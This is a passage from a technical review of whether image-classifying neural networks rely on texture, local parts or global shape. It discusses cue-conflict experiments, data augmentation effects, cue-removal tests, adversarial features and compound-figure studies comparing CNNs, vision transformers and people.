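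The paper also derives a rule for very wide networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, the most common nonlinear units. Such a network is more sensitive to whichever cue has the larger product aμ, where a is the cue's strength and μ is the average distance of a class from the dividing line, in standard deviations. A predictivity of 90% corresponds to a μ of 1.28, and 85% to 1.04. By this rule, texture in the example would need to be only about 1.24 times as strong as shape for the network to be more sensitive to it. The proof relies on several approximations and gives only the direction of the bias.

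Larger cues were also more available. When the colours of a circle and a square both indicated the label, a ResNet-18 relied too much on the larger object, even when its colour was less reliable. Textures and backgrounds usually fill much of a photograph, which may be why networks learn to use them so readily. In photographs of birds against land or water, networks used the background more than its reliability justified. They used it less when the researchers enlarged the bird or removed patches or colour from the background.

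Availability is harder to determine in photographs than in artificial data. If the only evidence that a background is available is that networks overuse it, then availability can't explain the overuse. The experiments that altered the background avoid this circularity because the researchers chose the changes before seeing their effect. But a feature's availability may not be fully separable from its correlation with the true label. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability rises with this correlation, and that the measure can miss a shortcut that the network learns later than others.

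### What happens to the cue that loses

Hermann and Lampinen found that a cue's complexity can have the same effect as its weakness. They gave a small network strings of 32 zeros and ones. Half of each string carried an easy cue, which a weighted sum of the inputs could detect, and the other half carried a hard cue, which depended on whether exactly one of two inputs was on. The network preferred the easy cue even when its predictivity was 80% and the hard cue's was 90%. They could recover the hard cue from the network's last hidden layer only when the network was using it.

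In their experiments with images, the cue that a network didn't use usually remained in weaker form. After AlexNet had trained on images in which colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, shape was harder to read from some of its layers than before training. Training had partly suppressed shape because colour already predicted the label. Even so, unused cues often remained readable above chance, which is one way a network can detect shape without preferring it.

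In the same experiments, the networks favoured shape over texture, which is evidence that texture is not always the easier cue. When Hermann and colleagues trained CNNs to classify images with conflicting cues by either shape or texture, the networks learned shape at least as easily as texture. With compound letters, where the two levels differ only in scale, AlexNet needed less data and less time to learn the large letter than the small ones. Something about ordinary training on ImageNet must therefore make networks favour local cues.

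### How the training recipe changes the cue

Networks favour local cues partly because developers alter the images during training, a practice called data augmentation. The standard alteration for ImageNet is the random crop, which cuts out a piece covering 8% to 100% of the image and enlarges it to full size. A small crop from a photograph of a cat may contain fur but none of the outline, and its label is still "cat". Random crops therefore make shape a less reliable cue but leave texture mostly intact.

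Hermann and colleagues measured the effect with shape bias, the share of shape answers among all answers that match either the shape or the texture of a cue-conflict image. Replacing random crops with a fixed crop from the centre raised the shape bias of all four CNNs they tested by 4.6 to 9.3 percentage points. ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, but its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%. The other three networks also lost accuracy. Developers who choose the training recipe with the best ImageNet score will therefore tend to choose one that favours texture.

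Other alterations work in the opposite direction. Blur and noise obscure fine surface patterns but leave large outlines visible, and colour distortion makes colour a less reliable cue. The researchers added these to ResNet-50's training one at a time, so each row of the table includes all the changes above it.

| Training recipe | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers | ImageNet accuracy |
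|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with random crops | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| + colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
| + blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
| + crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| + more frequent alterations | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% |
| + training three times as long | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

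Simple changes to the images raised the shape bias from 19.5% to 55.2%, and longer training brought it to 62.2%, without any change to the network's design. The 62.2% figure makes the network seem more like humans than it is, because the network gave the label that matched the shape for only 38.3% of the images. For about as many, its label matched neither cue. Its shape bias rose partly because it gave half as many texture answers as before.

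The training objective and the architecture mattered less. SimCLR, a method that learns from unlabelled images by matching altered copies of the same picture, gave ResNet-50 a shape bias of 37.0%. Training with labels and the same alterations gave it 40.4%, so the alterations probably account for most of SimCLR's advantage over standard training. Replacing every convolution with local attention changed the shape bias only slightly, from 23.2% to 20.2%. The researchers concluded that people and CNNs may differ in shape bias mainly because they learn from different data.

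Training conditions can also favour the arrangement of parts. Jang, Sinha and Boix (2025), in *Configural processing as an optimized strategy for robust object recognition in neural networks*, trained networks on letter stimuli that offered both local features and configural cues. Configural cues helped the networks generalise to rotated and rescaled stimuli and to new sets of features, and they dominated when both kinds of cue were available. Sensitivity to them appeared in later layers, without feedback connections, and the findings extended to images of faces. So a network with no built-in preference for arrangement can acquire one if using arrangement improves its performance in training. ImageNet gives networks little reason to do so, because BagNets can largely solve it without using arrangement.

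### People kept to shape when another cue was better

If the difference came only from the data, people should also change cues when the data change. *Feature blindness* (Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers, 2022) tested this by teaching people and CNNs five categories of invented figures made of coloured patches grouped into segments. In the most informative experiments, each category's shape appeared in only 80% of its training images, while a second cue appeared in all of them. Depending on the experiment, the second cue was a patch of a particular colour in a particular place, the colour of one segment, the average size of the patches or the colour of the whole figure.

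A learner who followed shape and guessed on the rest would get 84% of the training images right, while one who followed the second cue would get them all right. Yet with the first three of these cues, the participants relied on shape. On test figures that contained the second cue but no coherent shape, they got between 18% and 24% right, close to the 20% expected from guessing. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet instead relied almost entirely on the second cue.

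The colour of the whole figure was the exception. When colour and shape were equally predictive, 12 of 25 participants relied on shape and 13 on colour. When colour was more predictive, only 7 of another 25 relied on shape. So people favoured global information, of which shape was only one kind.

Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers then used a version of ResNet-50 that others had trained on stylised images to raise its shape bias. In one test they froze all but its last layer. The network still switched to the second cue when that cue was more predictive. A shape bias that a network learns from one set of images may therefore not carry over to new categories, although people's did.

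People don't seem to rely on shape by choice, however. When the researchers removed coherent shapes, participants learned to use the colour of the whole figure almost perfectly (98.7%) and patch size moderately well (52.4%), but they remained at chance with the colour of one segment or the position of one patch. In a follow-up, new participants were told which cue to look for, saw each figure for three seconds instead of one and could earn a larger bonus, but they still couldn't learn those two local cues. The researchers suggest this is partly because working memory is limited, and the task requires people to compare several colours or places with what they remember of earlier figures. A CNN has no such limit, so it can use local cues that people find too demanding. Participants had also spent their whole lives in a world where shape is useful, and an hour or so with new figures may not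 be enough to override that experience.

### The band of detail that people and networks use

People also use a narrower range of spatial detail than networks do. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, asked 14 people and 76 networks to sort ImageNet photographs into 16 categories. They made the images grey and low in contrast, then added noise in one of seven bands of spatial frequency, from coarse blotches to fine grain. For each band, they measured how much noise reduced accuracy to 50%. A viewer relies on the bands where a little noise greatly reduces accuracy, and together these bands form the viewer's channel.

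The human channel was one octave wide, so its upper frequency was twice its lower one. Earlier research had found about the same width for letters. The networks' channels ranged from 2.3 octaves for a vision transformer to almost 6 for a ResNet-50 trained on deliberately disturbed images. Six octaves is a 64-fold range of frequencies. Networks with narrower channels tended to have a stronger shape bias. Channel width alone accounted for 29% of the variation in shape bias between networks, and width, centre and noise sensitivity together accounted for 51%.

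The networks' channels extended beyond the human one in both directions, and noise too coarse to bother people also harmed the networks. The difference is therefore not simply that people use coarse shape and networks use fine texture. The method also shows only which frequencies matter, and a viewer could use the same frequencies to see an outline or a patch of fur. Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether narrowing a network's channel would change its behaviour.

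### Cues that people cannot see

Networks can also learn from patterns too faint for people to notice. The evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes, often invisible to people, that make a network give a wrong answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these changes often alter patterns that really predict the label. Many researchers had previously treated the errors as quirks of high-dimensional data or of a particular training set.

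They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after an adversary has made the worst permitted change δ to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

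Here ρ is a correlation, not the predictivity defined above. A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. Standard training does not distinguish between robust and non-robust useful features, because both lower the loss.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" showed that non-robust features exist in ordinary photographs. Each training image was changed very slightly until a standard network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, and was then relabelled as that class. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat", so to a person the labels looked wrong throughout the new training set. Yet a new network trained on this set performed well on unaltered, correctly labelled test images. It could have learned this only from the faint patterns that the changes had introduced, so those patterns must also occur in real photographs of cats.

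*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical analysis of these findings, concludes that such features can't be accidents of one training set, since they help predict labels for new natural images. But not every adversarial example exploits useful features. Ilyas and colleagues cite Nakkiran, who constructed some that don't.

Unlike these hidden patterns, fur is visible to people, and a tiny change to the pixels won't turn it into elephant hide. But relying on either kind of cue lowers the loss if it helps to predict the label, whether or not people would accept that cue as part of what makes something a cat. A network that relies on local cues may therefore be doing what its training rewarded, even where people would say it had learned the wrong concept.

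## Measuring texture bias and the dispute over whether it exists

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* reports the best-known evidence that networks rely on local cues. In its cue-conflict experiment, Geirhos and colleagues showed people and networks images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, and recorded whether they named the shape or the texture.

### How the researchers made the images

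They began with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as cat, bottle and truck. They added 48 texture images, three for each category. The animal textures were mostly close-ups of skin or fur. Bottles and clocks have no such distinctive surface, so the researchers used pictures of many bottles or many clocks side by side. They kept only images that all four networks classified correctly, so that every network could recognise both images used to make each mixed image.

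They mixed the images by style transfer, a technique that other researchers had developed for redrawing a photograph in the style of a painting. It uses a trained CNN as a measuring instrument. A program adjusts the pixels of a new image until the CNN's filters respond to it much as they do to the object photograph, position by position. At the same time, it matches the new image to the texture picture on a summary called the Gram matrix:

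$$G_{ij} = \sum_{p} F_{ip}\,F_{jp}$$

Here F<sub>ip</sub> is the response of filter i at position p. Each entry of the matrix measures how strongly two filters respond together, summed over the whole picture. The sum discards position, so the matrix records which local patterns the picture contains but not where they are.

The 160 photographs and 48 textures can be paired in 7,680 ways. Geirhos and colleagues made five images for each of the 256 combinations of shape category and texture category, 1,280 in total. They excluded the 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same category, such as a bicycle with bicycle texture, and analyzed the remaining 1,200.

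### How people and networks answered

Ten people saw all 1,280 images. Each image appeared for a fraction of a second (the paper gives 300 milliseconds in one place and 200 in another), then a noise pattern covered it to limit further visual processing. Participants had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 category icons. The instructions did not mention shape or texture and said that no answer was right or wrong. The researchers mapped the networks' 1,000 ImageNet classes to the same 16 categories, so "tabby cat" counted as "cat".

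If n<sub>s</sub> answers match the shape and n<sub>t</sub> match the texture, then

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

For example, when Hermann and colleagues tested VGG-16, it gave the shape answer for 7.6% of the images and the texture answer for 60.1%. Its shape bias was therefore 7.6 / (7.6 + 60.1), or 11.2%. The remaining 32% of its answers matched neither cue and don't affect the score.

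The original experiment gave these results:

| Tested | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

These four networks date from 2012 to 2015, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. Scores also vary between copies of the same network. AlexNet scored 42.9% here, 28.2% in tests by Hermann and colleagues, and 26.4% in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026). But all of these scores are far below the human one.

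To check their results, Geirhos and colleagues told ten new participants to go by shape, who answered almost the same way as under the neutral instructions. Another ten were told to ignore shape and click the texture category, but still showed a substantial shape bias. Deeper, wider and more compact CNNs also favoured texture, as did one trained on Open Images, a different collection of photographs, but a ResNet-50 trained on stylised images favoured shape.

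Geirhos and colleagues had also tried removing texture. CNNs were much worse than people at recognising black silhouettes and drawings made only of edges. But such pictures look very different from the photographs in ImageNet, so the networks may have done worse because the pictures were unfamiliar. The researchers used style transfer partly to avoid this problem.

### What the texture images contain

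The "textures" in the experiment included recognisable shapes. A picture filled with bottles contains dozens of bottle outlines, and a network that labels a bear covered in bottles as "bottle" may be responding to one of those outlines. Burgert and colleagues object that the texture images contained colour, contours and parts of silhouettes as well as texture. The Gram matrix doesn't exclude shapes, because a filter that responds to the neck of a bottle contributes to it just as a filter for fur does.

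Geirhos and colleagues recognized the overlap. They defined texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, and noted that many bottles side by side can count as texture although a single bottle does not. This fits Kimchi and Palmer's finding that people see many small elements as a material, though a network whose filters respond to each element may not process them that way.

People also had trouble reading the mixed images. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in cue-conflict images. They got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture only 42% of the time. In the check where people were told to go by texture, they kept choosing shape, which Geirhos and colleagues took as a sign that people find shape very hard to ignore. The low score for texture casts doubt on this interpretation, because the participants in that check may often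 have been unable to tell what the texture was.

Style transfer also covers the whole picture with the texture, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of it. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, tested whether this matters by fading the background to white in steps. Their procedure resembled the word-learning experiments with children. They compared each image with one that had the same shape and one that had the same texture, and recorded which of the two was closer to it in the network's last layer before classification.

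ResNet-50 matched by shape in 2% of trials with the original backgrounds and in slightly more than half with white backgrounds. Vision transformers reached 70–80%. An untrained ResNet-50 with random weights also matched mostly by shape. This suggested that the matches might be due to overlapping pixels, so Tartaglini and colleagues moved the objects to random positions. The networks still matched by shape more often than expected by chance.

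The experiment shows that the shape bias depends heavily on how much of each cue the experimenter puts into the image. It doesn't establish which cue ResNet-50 relies on more in photographs, because a white background removes some of the texture and also gives the object a crisp outline it lacked before.

Burgert and colleagues also object that the 16 icons human participants clicked showed silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to match shapes, especially when they were unsure. This is plausible, but they didn't repeat the cue-conflict test with words instead of icons, so their work doesn't show how much the icons contributed. The effect would have to be very large to bring people down from 95.9% to the level of the networks.

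### What the score leaves out

Kim and colleagues point out that shape bias, being a ratio, does not measure how often a network recognises either cue. A network that gives the shape answer for 8% of images and the texture answer for 2% has a shape bias of 80%. A network that gives the shape answer for 80% and the texture answer for 20% has the same shape bias, although it recognises the cues far more often.

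They also object to the restricted set of answers. Suppose a network ranks rabbit first and cat second for an image. If rabbit isn't among the permitted categories, the experimenter records "cat", even though the network's top answer was rabbit. Across the CNNs they tested, restricting the answers in this way raised the rate of shape answers from 4% to 20% and of texture answers from 21% to 30%.

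Without the restriction, most of the CNNs tested would appear slightly more biased towards texture, so this objection doesn't help the case against texture bias. Shape answers gained more from the restriction than texture answers did, and 13 of the 14 CNNs in the paper's comparison of architectures had a higher shape bias with restricted answers than with all 1,000 classes. ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.4% to 22.2%.

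### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues presented tests at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, that removed cues to measure which ones networks rely on rather than which ones they favor.

They used 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 from each of 16 categories, in five versions:

- the original photograph
- the photograph cut into a 3×3 grid of squares and shuffled, to destroy global shape
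- the photograph cut into a 6×6 grid and shuffled, to destroy local shape as well
- a smoothed version that blurs fine surface detail but keeps strong edges, to weaken texture
- a greyscale version, to remove colour

Twenty people each saw only one version of any photograph, for 200 milliseconds, and then chose a category from an alphabetical list or clicked "not clear". The table gives accuracy on the original photographs, then the share of that accuracy that remained for each other version.

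| Tested | Original accuracy | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Smoothed | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.9% | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 95.4% | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 93.1% | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (a newer CNN) | 94.0% | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| EfficientNet (CNN) | 85.6% | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
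| ViT | 92.9% | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP (ViT trained with captions) | 93.6% | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy after smoothing but only 28% after the 6×6 shuffle. Burgert and colleagues concluded that CNNs depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. The two ResNet-50s have the same architecture, so the difference between 28% and 62% must come from training. But a newer design or training recipe doesn't always improve the result, since EfficientNet did even worse than the standard ResNet-50.

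The human results support the "global-first" view less than one might expect. People kept 96.5% of their accuracy after the 3×3 shuffle, so they hardly needed the overall arrangement to tell a truck from a bird. They may have mentally reassembled the object, or recognised it from a single large piece. They differed from the standard ResNet-50 mostly in their ability to cope with small pieces.

The scoring also exaggerates the gap between networks and people. Burgert and colleagues counted a network's answer as correct only if the network gave the correct category a probability above 0.5, and people faced no such requirement. When they took the highest-scoring category as the network's answer instead, the standard ResNet-50 kept 36% of its accuracy after the 6×6 shuffle, and the newer ConvNeXtV2 kept 75%, about the same as people.

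### Were the removals equally strong?

Burgert and colleagues' measurements suggest that shuffling removed more shape than smoothing removed texture. On a scale where the original photograph scores 1, smoothing lowered the texture score to 0.52, while the 6×6 shuffle lowered the shape score to 0.18. A network that relied on both cues equally could therefore lose more accuracy from the shuffle than from smoothing.

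According to the same measurements, shuffling left texture intact, with a score of 1.00. But that score depends on variation within 11-pixel windows and on fine detail across the image, so it can't detect damage to a coarser texture, such as the patches on a giraffe.

A 6×6 shuffle divides an image 224 pixels wide into squares about 37 pixels wide. The largest patch that a BagNet can use is 33 pixels wide, and only about 3% of the possible positions for such a patch in the original photograph lie within a single square. The shuffle cuts through the patches at all other positions, whether they contain an eye, a wheel or a piece of fur. With a 3×3 grid, about 44% stay intact. A network that depended on patches of this size would do fairly well after the 3×3 shuffle and badly after the 6×6 one, much like the standard ResNet-50. This would be true whether the network used the patches for local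 shape or for texture.

Shuffling also creates edges where the squares meet. To measure their effect, Burgert and colleagues copied these edges from shuffled images, as lines two pixels wide, onto the unshuffled photographs. With an 8×8 grid, the lines alone reduced the standard ResNet-50 to 54% of its original accuracy, and shuffling reduced it to 7%. So the lines could account for about half of the loss. The newer ConvNeXtV2 kept 91% of its accuracy with the lines and 35% with shuffling. Burgert and colleagues are right that false edges don't explain the whole effect, but some of ConvNeXtV2's apparent advantage comes from being less affected by them.

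Training may have prepared newer networks for this kind of damage. Many modern training recipes, including those for the second ResNet-50 and ConvNeXtV2, paste a rectangle from one image into another. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that similarities between their transformations and the alterations used in training may have affected the results.

The choice of photographs is another weakness. For most categories, the researchers used those that a ResNet-50 classified most confidently, adding some by hand for aeroplanes, knives and ovens. Confidently classified photographs are likely to be clear and typical, with several cues to the category, so a network could lose one cue and still use the others. In a separate analysis of all 1,000 ImageNet classes, ResNet-50 kept an average of only 62% of its accuracy after smoothing and 24% after the 6×6 shuffle. The loss from smoothing was almost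 twice as large as in the main experiment, though that may partly be because the 1,000 classes include many similar breeds. Local shape still mattered more than texture in 88% of the classes, with exceptions including zebras, corn and stone walls.

Jiang and colleagues tried to make the comparison fairer by matching the damage. They blurred images to weaken texture. To disrupt shape, they bent and stretched images instead of cutting them up, which avoids false edges. They then estimated how much each change blurred the distinctions between categories. For this, they described every image by its patterns at several scales, using fixed formulas, and calculated how far apart the categories were compared with the spread within each category. If J is that ratio, the damage is

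$$\text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{original}}}$$

where SDI stands for Semantic Degradation Index. If J falls from 2.0 to 1.5, the SDI is 0.25. When Jiang and colleagues compared blurring and bending at similar SDI values, all five CNNs lost more accuracy from blurring. They concluded that CNNs depend more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues had found.

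This doesn't settle the matter either. The fixed formulas may miss information that a trained network uses, so equal SDI values don't guarantee an equal loss of that information. Blurring also removes more than texture, since it softens the edge of an eye along with the fur around it. In Burgert and colleagues' measurements, a blur of the strength that Jiang and colleagues used as their standard example lowered the shape score to 0.66. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the transformations, networks and images they tested.

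### Medical and satellite images

The cue that matters most for everyday photographs may not matter most for other kinds of images. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on five medical and five satellite or aerial image datasets, then repeated the removal tests with scores adjusted for guessing.

The medical networks generally depended most on colour, except on a collection of chest X-rays, which have no colour to remove. Doctors also use colour when they examine stained tissue or a mole, so this reliance isn't necessarily a mistake. Smoothing moderately reduced accuracy on images of tissue samples and blood cells but had little effect on images of the retina or skin. Smoothing caused large losses in all five collections of satellite and aerial images. Removing colour from these images also noticeably reduced accuracy, while shuffling them reduced it less than it did for everyday photographs.

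Farmland and residential areas have no standard outline, and people recognise them from above largely by their repeating patterns. A network that identifies farmland by texture may therefore be using the concept people intended. The effects of training on one kind of image also carry over to another to some extent. On satellite and aerial images, ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet relied somewhat less on texture and colour, and slightly more on shape, than those trained only on these images.

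### Measuring each cue separately

Kim and colleagues took a third approach with REFINED-BIAS, a test in which each image contains only one cue. They chose ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses and clocks, and ten that people recognise mainly by surface, such as honeycombs, strawberries and cheetahs. They collected 300 photographs for each. For the shape categories, they traced the object's contours, including some inner ones, in white on black. For the texture categories, they cut patches from inside the object, away from its outline, and rearranged them to fill the image. In a study, 66 people identified 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures, compared with 78% and 42% for cue-conflict images.

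Instead of asking whether a network's first choice is right, the test records how high the correct class ranks among all the classes. A network's sensitivity to shape is the average of 1 divided by that rank:

$$\text{shape sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

Here N is the number of shape images and r<sub>i</sub> is the rank of the correct class for image i. Texture sensitivity has the same formula. Shape preference is shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities.

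Suppose two networks each see four shape images and four texture images:

| Network | Ranks for shape | Shape sensitivity | Ranks for texture | Texture sensitivity | Shape preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 2, 4 | 0.69 | 1, 2, 4, 4 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| B | 8, 8, 16, 32 | 0.09 | 8, 16, 32, 32 | 0.06 | 0.58 |

For network A, shape sensitivity is (1 + 1 + ½ + ¼) / 4 = 0.69. Network B ranks every correct class eight times lower, so its sensitivities are one-eighth as large, but its preference is the same. The difference between the networks therefore appears in the sensitivities but not in any ratio of them.

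Kim and colleagues obtained these results for real networks:

| Network | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 0.05 | 0.72 | 46.4% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 0.24 | 0.80 | 64.2% |
| VGG-16 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 73.4% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 0.56 | 0.57 | 76.1% |
| ResNet-50, trained on mixed images | 0.83 | 0.67 | 80.1% |
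| ViT-B | 0.72 | 0.64 | 79.0% |

The BagNets are a useful check because they can't see the whole outline of a large object, and they had high texture sensitivity and low shape sensitivity. The standard ResNet-50 was about equally sensitive to both cues, although its shape bias on cue-conflict images was only 22%. A ResNet-50 trained to withstand strong adversarial changes had a shape bias of 74%, but it hadn't become better at recognising shapes, since its shape sensitivity was only 0.43, lower than that of the standard version.

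Kim and colleagues compared 32 ResNet-50s trained in different ways and found that accuracy on ImageNet rose with sensitivity to both shape and texture. Cue-conflict scores had instead linked higher accuracy to a stronger texture preference among these models, and to a stronger shape preference among models with different architectures. On the researchers' own test, higher accuracy went with a stronger shape preference in both comparisons.

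The finding that both cues help is plausible, but it is only a correlation. Eight of the 32 networks were trained on mixed images, and all eight had higher accuracy and greater sensitivity to both cues than the standard ResNet-50. Their training may simply have made them better at recognising everything. Because accuracy was measured on ordinary ImageNet images, the result also doesn't show that networks sensitive to both cues perform better under new conditions.

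CNNs with larger receptive fields tended to be more sensitive to shape and less sensitive to texture. From VGG-11 to the deeper VGG-19, for example, shape sensitivity rose from 0.45 to 0.61, while texture sensitivity fell from 0.74 to 0.62.

Equal sensitivities on REFINED-BIAS don't mean that a network gives shape and texture equal weight, because the shape and texture images come from different categories and may not be equally hard. White contours on black also look less like ordinary photographs than patches of honeycomb do. The cues never compete, so the test measures how well a network detects each one alone, not which it would follow in a photograph. Kim and colleagues consider the test valid partly because training meant to encourage the use of shape raised shape preference, as they had expected. But when they used categories without a distinctive shape or texture, that effect was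 no longer statistically significant. Results for categories with a distinctive shape or texture, such as hourglasses and honeycombs, may therefore not hold for others, such as dogs and chairs.

### Local may be right where texture is wrong

The strict claim that CNNs recognise objects by texture has not held up well. Many of the original textures contained small shapes, and a standard ResNet-50 can recognise contours about as well as surfaces when they are presented separately. But the opposite claim, that CNNs rely on shape, is true only if "shape" includes the shapes of small parts. Burgert and colleagues themselves describe reliance on local shape as the standard network's main weakness.

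The experiments agree better on scale, with three results showing that networks depend on information from small regions. The Gram matrix that defines the "texture" in cue-conflict images records local patterns without their positions, and older CNNs usually classify by that texture when it conflicts with the object's form. The standard ResNet-50 loses most of its accuracy when shuffling an image cuts through nearly all patches 33 pixels wide. CNNs also do worse when blurring removes fine detail. The information is local whether it comes from fur or from an eye, although the evidence is strongest for older CNNs with standard training.

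The choice of word affects which mistakes to expect. A network that recognises cats by their fur will fail on a hairless cat. One that recognises them by their ears, eyes and paws will probably get the hairless cat right, but it may also call a jumble of those parts a cat. None of the tests described here can rule out that a network ignores how parts are arranged, because even a contour drawing of an hourglass contains distinctive parts. A test that could would need images that keep the parts and change only their arrangement, which is the idea behind the configural shape score.

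## Testing whether networks use the arrangement of parts

Navon's hypothesis is that people perceive the whole before the parts. Psychologists test it by measuring response times and by showing figures very briefly. These methods don't work on an ordinary image classifier, which passes every image through its layers once and takes the same time for easy and hard figures. Researchers can instead measure how accurately the network labels the whole and the parts, how much its internal activity differs between two figures, and at which layer a difference appears.

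A CNN's layers process an image in sequence, but their order cannot substitute for the order of human perception over time. The early layers respond only to small regions, so small letters register before large ones whatever the network has learned. A CNN can therefore be compared with people on global advantage (which level has more influence on the result) but not on global precedence (which level is processed first). In a vision transformer, patches can exchange information across the whole image from the first layer, so the order in which local and global information emerges is an open question.

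### Compound figures shown to CNNs

Rezvani, Shekarizeh and Sabokrou (2023), in *Global-Local Processing in Convolutional Neural Networks*, further trained two pretrained CNNs, ResNet18 and InceptionV3, on 3,000 images of plain circles and squares. They then tested the networks on 4,152 compound figures, such as a large circle made of small squares, and scored the answers against both the small shapes and the large one. They also tested a small network of their own, the Global Advantage Stream, which blurs each image before extracting features.

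| Network | Accuracy on small shapes | Accuracy on large shape |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 85.2% | 53.7% |
| InceptionV3 | 75.6% | 62.2% |
| Global Advantage Stream | 56.4% | 86.3% |

The scores are evidence of which shapes the networks tend to follow, not of which they can detect. ResNet18 may therefore have registered the large shape, even though 53.7% is close to chance with two possible answers. A network that always followed the small shapes would score 100% on them and still be right about the large shape whenever the two matched. If they matched in half of the figures, the scores imply that ResNet18 followed the small shapes in about 82% of the conflicts, InceptionV3 in about 63% and the blurring network in about 20%.

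A plain circle always has both a round outline and curved edges, so a network could label the training images correctly from either one, as with the cats and elephants. CNNs can learn the large level when the labels require it, as AlexNet did in the experiments by Hermann and colleagues.

The blurring network's success is weak evidence that it uses the arrangement of parts, because blurring turns a circle of small squares into a thick ring, which a network can recognise without relating any parts to each other. Kimchi raised the same problem in work on people.

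### Distances instead of answers

A second approach avoids labels altogether. Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, compared pairs of compound figures that differed only in the large shape with pairs that differed only in the small ones. If d<sub>g</sub> is the average distance between figures in the first set of pairs and d<sub>l</sub> the average distance in the second, the global advantage index is

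$$\text{GA} = \frac{d_g - d_l}{d_g + d_l}$$

For a network, the distance is the difference between the activity two images produce in a given layer. For people, it is 1 divided by the time they take to find one figure among copies of the other, because people search more slowly when the figures look alike. If they need 1 second when the large shape differs and 1.5 seconds when the small shapes differ, the distances are 1 and 0.67, and the index is 0.33 / 1.67 = 0.2. A negative index means changes to the small shapes have the greater effect.

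VGG-16 had a slightly positive index in its first layers and a strongly negative one in its last. AlexNet, GoogLeNet and two ResNets also lacked a global advantage in their final layers, but a VGG-16 with random weights had a clear global advantage. Jacob and colleagues concluded that training on ImageNet removes an advantage that the architecture provides. They suspect this is because about 90 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds, and telling breeds apart takes fine detail, but they didn't test this.

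The untrained network's positive index also makes the measure harder to interpret. Random weights can't contain any knowledge of shape, so the index is probably positive because changing the large shape alters more of the image than changing the small ones does. Tartaglini and colleagues had a similar result with an untrained ResNet-50. A positive index is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned to use global structure. A negative index is more informative, since training must have overcome the initial tendency toward a positive one.

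Rajesh, Jacob and Arun (2024), in *Brain-like emergent properties in deep networks*, applied the same index to 14 networks trained on ImageNet, two from each of seven families. Only the plain ViTs, which follow the original design, came close to the human value. The CNNs and two modified kinds of transformer, Swin and DeiT, did not. ViTs trained on scenes or faces also came close.

Rajesh and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to architecture. Swin's failure fits this explanation, because Swin restricts attention to small windows, which makes it more like a CNN. DeiT's failure is harder to explain this way, because its design is almost identical to that of a plain ViT. The researchers note that DeiT differs by learning partly from imitating a CNN's outputs, so training, as well as architecture, can apparently remove a transformer's advantage.

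A near-human value on this index doesn't make a network human-like in general. The paper measured a range of perceptual effects, including the tendency to confuse mirror images. The ViT-B that passed the global test showed six of these effects, while InceptionV3, a CNN, showed ten.

### Silhouettes with broken wholes and broken edges

Real objects allow a more direct test, because an experimenter can disrupt the overall shape while keeping the parts intact, or do the reverse. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (Baker, Lu and colleagues, 2018) did both with black silhouettes. Earlier in the study, VGG-19 had put the right label among its top five for 20 of 40 silhouettes, compared with 2 of 40 line drawings and 2 of 20 glass figurines. So it could use contours to some extent when the image contained no competing cues.

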